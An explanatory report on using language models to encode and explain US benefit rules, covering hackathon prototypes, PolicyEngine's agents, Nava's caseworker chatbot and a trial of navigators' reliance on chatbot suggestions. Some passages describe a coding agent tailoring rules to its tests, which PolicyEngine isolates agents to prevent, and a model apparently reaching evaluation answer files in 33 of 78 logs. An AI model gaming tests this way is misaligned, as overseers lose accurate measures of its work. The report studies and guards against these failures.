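In 2024, Georgetown's team sent GPT-4o prompts and received text. Developers now also use coding agents, LLM systems that can read files, write code, run it and fix what fails. Errors like the undefined "head of household" variable are easier for an agent to catch, because the program crashes when the agent runs it. The overly broad caretaker exemption would not cause a crash, so to catch it an agent needs a test that includes a caretaker who should have to register.

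At Demo Day, PolicyEngine presented a tool for explaining benefit calculations. It has since built a team of agents for encoding rules. PolicyEngine says a user can start the whole process with one command that names a program, such as Idaho's energy assistance. One agent gathers the official sources, a second writes tests and a third writes the rules. According to PolicyEngine's documentation, the second and third work in isolation so that the agent writing the rules cannot tailor them to the tests.

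The model being tested needs to be isolated from the evaluation files. Bae had to discard a first round of results after finding the names of these files in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, Gemini gave the correct revenue ceiling in every case Bae compared, even without being given the law. Its accuracy fell to 60% after Bae moved the model to a separate folder.

PolicyEngine says it also instructs agents to read the law first and not to write values directly into the logic. These instructions address other weaknesses from Experiment 4, but the documentation does not include accuracy figures, so it is hard to know how well they work. Separate agents can also misread the same sentence in the same way, in which case the code passes the test even though both the code and the test are wrong.

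To catch that kind of error, developers need an outside source of answers to compare with. The Rules Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that encodes laws, plans to run automated tests, then make that comparison, and only then use LLMs as reviewers. For taxes, developers can compare results with established calculators. For SNAP and Medicaid, the obvious sources are the states' eligibility systems and the test cases that many states already have. Georgetown's team recommended comparing LLM output with both, but an outside developer would need a state's cooperation. As of March 2025, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

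## Tools for applicants, navigators and caseworkers

Many of the teams built tools for people applying for benefits or handling cases. Three of these teams did work relevant to whether an LLM should calculate benefits itself or leave that to ordinary software.

### Calculating a benefit

The RAGTag SNAPpers, data scientists Evelyn Siu and Sophie Logan, gave GPT-4o mini the federal SNAP regulations through RAG and had the model itself calculate the benefit for 259 applications from the District of Columbia, according to Digital Government Hub's *The RAGTag SNAPpers at Policy2Code Demo Day at BenCon 2024*. The cases came from 2022 quality-control data, which the government collects by checking a sample of SNAP cases for errors.

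The Digital Benefits Network reports that the model generally interpreted the rules accurately and laid out its calculations clearly. But it sometimes applied deductions in the wrong order, and it had trouble with the term "shelter costs". Neither source reports how often the model made these mistakes.

The order matters because SNAP's shelter deduction depends on the other deductions. It is the amount by which a household's shelter costs exceed half of the income left after those deductions. The benefit is then the maximum for the household's size minus 30% of its net income. Take an invented household that earns $2,000 a month and pays $850 in rent and $250 for utilities:

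| | Shelter deduction last (correct) | Shelter deduction first (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Earned income deduction (20%) | $400 | $400 |
| Standard deduction (invented) | $200 | $200 |
| Half of the income used for the shelter test | $700 | $1,000 |
| Shelter deduction | $400 | $100 |
| Net income | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| Amount subtracted from the maximum benefit | $300 | $390 |

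The wrong order would cost this household $90 a month.

The recap's account of shelter costs looks mistaken. According to the recap, shelter costs should include only rent, and the model was wrong to add utilities. But the federal regulation on SNAP income and deductions, 7 CFR 273.9, counts heating, electricity and water as shelter costs along with rent. If the recap describes the problem correctly, the people checking the model marked a correct answer as wrong. Counting only rent would reduce the invented household's shelter deduction to $150 and lower its benefit by $75 a month. Perhaps the team meant something narrower, such as a data field that held only the rent, in which case the model may have counted utilities twice.

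The Nava Labradors concluded that LLMs are poor tools for applying a strict formula, such as a benefit calculation, but useful for summarizing and interpreting text. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4o and other models struggled to do much better than chance at deciding who qualifies when several programs had overlapping requirements. The paper proposes having the LLM write a program that asks the user for the necessary facts.

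PolicyEngine's existing software calculates the benefit, and an LLM receives the steps and explains them. In an example from *AI Enters the Picture*, a chapter about PolicyEngine in the book Society in Silico, a family reads that it qualifies for WIC, a nutrition program for mothers and young children, because it has a child under five and its income is below 185% of the federal poverty level. The chapter dates this feature, the "Explain with AI" button, to March 2023, more than a year before the challenge.

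The chapter also cites a test in which GPT-4 got 33% of 276 true-or-false tax questions wrong, even when given the whole tax code. All the errors came from misreading the law rather than from arithmetic, so a calculator would not have helped. PolicyEngine's code contains the rules as well as the arithmetic. The LLM can still give a wrong reason for a correct number, but a user can check the explanation against the calculation.

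PolicyEngine later tested LLMs with and without its calculator. *PolicyBench v2*, by its chief executive Max Ghenis (2026), reported results for 100 invented households and 14 outputs, including SNAP, Medicaid and federal income tax. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the right answer 72.3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 70.8% and GPT-5.2 62.1%. Some of those answers were probably easy, because household incomes went up to $500,000 and the correct SNAP benefit for a rich household is zero. With access to the calculator, models scored 100%.

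That 100% means very little, because the answer key was PolicyEngine's own output and the scoring software took the number directly from the calculator instead of from the model's reply. Ghenis had made that change because the software had been picking income figures out of the replies by mistake. If a model didn't send the household's details to the calculator, the software supplied them. A model could therefore have given the user the wrong amount and still received full marks.

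The current version, described in PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench*, tests models only without tools. According to its documentation, the reference answers are "not administrative truth". A state could pay a different amount if PolicyEngine's code has an error. The scores without tools are still a good reason to leave the calculation to code. Newer models may do better than those of February 2026, but answers that are off by more than 10% in over a quarter of cases would be unacceptable in a benefits system.

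### Five smaller prototypes

mRelief, which helps people apply for SNAP, studied when to offer help. Clients responded to a simulated chatbot that contacted them by text message, and the team found that the best time to do so was within ten minutes of their starting an application. The experiment did not test whether an LLM would have given them correct advice.

Code the Dream built a RAG assistant that benefit navigators in North Carolina can use to look up programs and check a client's eligibility. POMs and Circumstance, a team from Beneficial Computing and Civic Tech Toronto, worked on two federal disability programs. The team wanted to turn the government's operations manual into plain-language logic and flowcharts for people with disabilities. It compared several RAG methods on a set of questions with known answers, but the Digital Benefits Network does not report the scores.

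Tech2i built a software application for Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program. Tech2i tried to prevent wrong answers by giving the LLM only relevant, current documents. This should help prevent errors from outdated rules, but Georgetown's experiments showed that a model can still misuse a passage from the right manual.

The startup Starlight and the city of South Bend, Indiana, built a chatbot for a program that helps households pay their energy bills. It drew on the official process documents and on material that trainers and navigators had put together, which may contain practical details missing from the official documents. The city planned to try the chatbot with residents during the next heating season, with staff on hand. The team had struggled to get administrators to work with an early-stage project and to arrange tests with real residents.

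There seem to be no published results from later use of any of these five tools.

### Nava's chatbot

Nava began with questions from navigators at Benefits Data Trust, the nonprofit behind the Rule Rangers team, such as whether an applicant should list a 20-year-old child who is at college and lives at home only in the summer. The first prototype broke each question into simpler ones, searched the nonprofit's database of rules and wrote an answer. Nava PBC's *Experimenting with AI-powered tools in public benefits*, published in July 2024, described the prototype's accuracy as "highly variable". Nava then had the model summarize the rules it found instead of answering the question, so that navigators could check the source.

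Nava kept that emphasis on sources when it prepared the chatbot for use in Los Angeles. Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* explains that each reply combines a summary written by the LLM with citations that the LLM does not edit. The model therefore cannot change the wording of a cited policy, but it can still summarize the policy incorrectly, so navigators have to check the summary against the cited text.

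Nava also tried a tool for finding local services, but it suggested Alcoholics Anonymous in response to a request for postpartum support, probably because it matched the word "support". A GPT-4o prototype that checked applicants' documents worked better, and Nava has since built a document checker for Pennsylvania. Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch* describes the checker as a response to the pressure that H.R. 1 put on states to reduce SNAP payment errors.

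### Do people catch the mistakes?

Gosciak and colleagues tested how a chatbot's accuracy affects the people who use it. Between May and July 2025, 125 people from nonprofits in Los Angeles took a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California SNAP. They were benefit navigators with about four years of experience on average, though the researchers call them caseworkers. The researchers asked them not to look anything up.

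The researchers randomly assigned 31 navigators to answer without help and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. They had generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and SNAP experts had helped pick the most useful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one. The researchers varied how many wrong suggestions each navigator saw to simulate chatbots of different accuracy, up to a perfect one.

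| Suggestions | Navigators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even mediocre suggestions helped on average, but the navigators were poor at catching wrong ones. The researchers had wrong suggestions for only 35 questions, most of them hard. On those questions, navigators got 38% right without suggestions, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, but that figure comes from just four questions, so the true effect could be quite different.

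Navigators also did not always follow correct advice. Even when every suggestion they saw was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Navigators whose suggestions were 80% to 93% correct averaged 73%, so they would have done better by copying the chatbot's suggestions.

The navigators had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between the perceived and actual accuracy of its suggestions was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Navigators reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. More experienced navigators did only slightly better on the test.

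A person who approves most of what a chatbot suggests, right or wrong, is a weak safeguard. This casts doubt on the organizers' lesson that tools with human review are the most likely to succeed in the near future. Navigators who saw suggestions typically spent 37 seconds on a question, about as long as those who did not, which is too little time for most people to check a SNAP rule.

The trial may understate what careful review can do, because the navigators could not look up the policy. Nava's chatbot, by contrast, links to its sources. The researchers think citations might help and are testing them in follow-up work, but note that busy navigators may not have time to read them. More than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading closely, but the results were similar when those participants were excluded.

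The trial also did not cover having a policy expert check a rules template or decision table before anyone uses it. The expert can spend a day on a rule that a navigator would have to check in a minute with a client waiting, and each correction then applies to every case. The confusion over "shelter costs" suggests that expert review works only if the reviewer knows the rules well.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that navigators should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible. That would prevent some harm but could also give up the largest gains. On the hard questions among the 35, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22% to 68%.

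### Nava's "40%" and the Los Angeles pilot

Nava's chatbot scored 85% on the study's multiple-choice questions and 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words. Clients' questions do not come with a list of possible answers, so the lower score is probably closer to the accuracy a navigator would see.

Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate in Nava's report on the project, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. The average gain in the trial was 21 percentage points, from 49% to 70%, a relative increase of about 44%. Nava's figure is therefore probably also relative, perhaps adjusted for the accuracy of its own chatbot. A gain of 40 percentage points would bring navigators to 89%, far above even the group with nearly perfect suggestions.

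Michael Chen of Nava is an author of both studies, and his colleague Martelle Esposito co-wrote the evaluation. The other authors are university researchers, and they published the trial's data and code along with results unfavorable to the product, such as the harm from wrong suggestions.

The trial measured accuracy on a test, while a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County measured use of the chatbot at work. Nava added it to Benefit Navigator, an online tool that helps staff find programs for their clients, and 61 people at six organizations took part. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. When Nava asked whether they would recommend it to colleagues, 40% were enthusiastic. The overall score, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was 11, which implies that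 29% were critics.

Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons why navigators did or didn't use the tool. Navigators liked getting a quick answer with sources while a client was in the office, and one used the chatbot to learn about tax credits for foster youth before advising sessions. But some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer, preferred official websites or worried that the chatbot's rules were out of date. The chatbot also could not list nearby shelters or hotlines, which many clients need more urgently than an explanation of SNAP.

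The evidence on how the tool affected navigators' burden was inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. But *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of Nava's full report, states that the tool reduced the effort of learning the rules. Chen and colleagues call the evidence for this only promising. They also found that the tool's replies required a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade but below the college level the policy manuals require.

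Benefit Navigator became available to every state and county in November 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit launches tool to help agencies field Medicaid, SNAP rule changes* (2025).

### The SNAP Policy Navigator

The SNAP Policy Navigator is a newer tool for government caseworkers, who decide whether people get benefits. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on government technology, announced on May 8, 2026, that it was developing the tool with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A caseworker can ask, for example, how a change in a client's income would affect the client's benefits, and get a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), Code for America stresses that the tool explains policy and leaves the eligibility decision to the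 caseworker.

The tool uses federal regulations, parts of state manuals and official policy directives. These sources could help it answer questions that public chatbots cannot answer because a state does not publish its memos. It may matter even more whether the tool asks caseworkers for missing facts. In Vals AI's June 2026 tests, letting models ask follow-up questions raised their scores by about 24.5 points on average, compared with 4.5 points for web search.

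Leaving the decision to caseworkers offers only limited protection if they follow wrong suggestions as readily as the navigators in Los Angeles did. Caseworkers may be better at spotting errors, since they have more training in SNAP and cover fewer programs. But their mistakes are more serious, because a caseworker who accepts a wrong suggestion can deny someone food benefits.

Code for America has not yet published any results for the Policy Navigator. Its *Our Anthropic partnership* describes the tool as the partnership's first pilot but gives no figures on accuracy or use. The tool could be tested with *SNAP scenarios*, a set of 500 questions based on common errors in SNAP cases, which can measure the accuracy of an LLM alone or of a person working with one.
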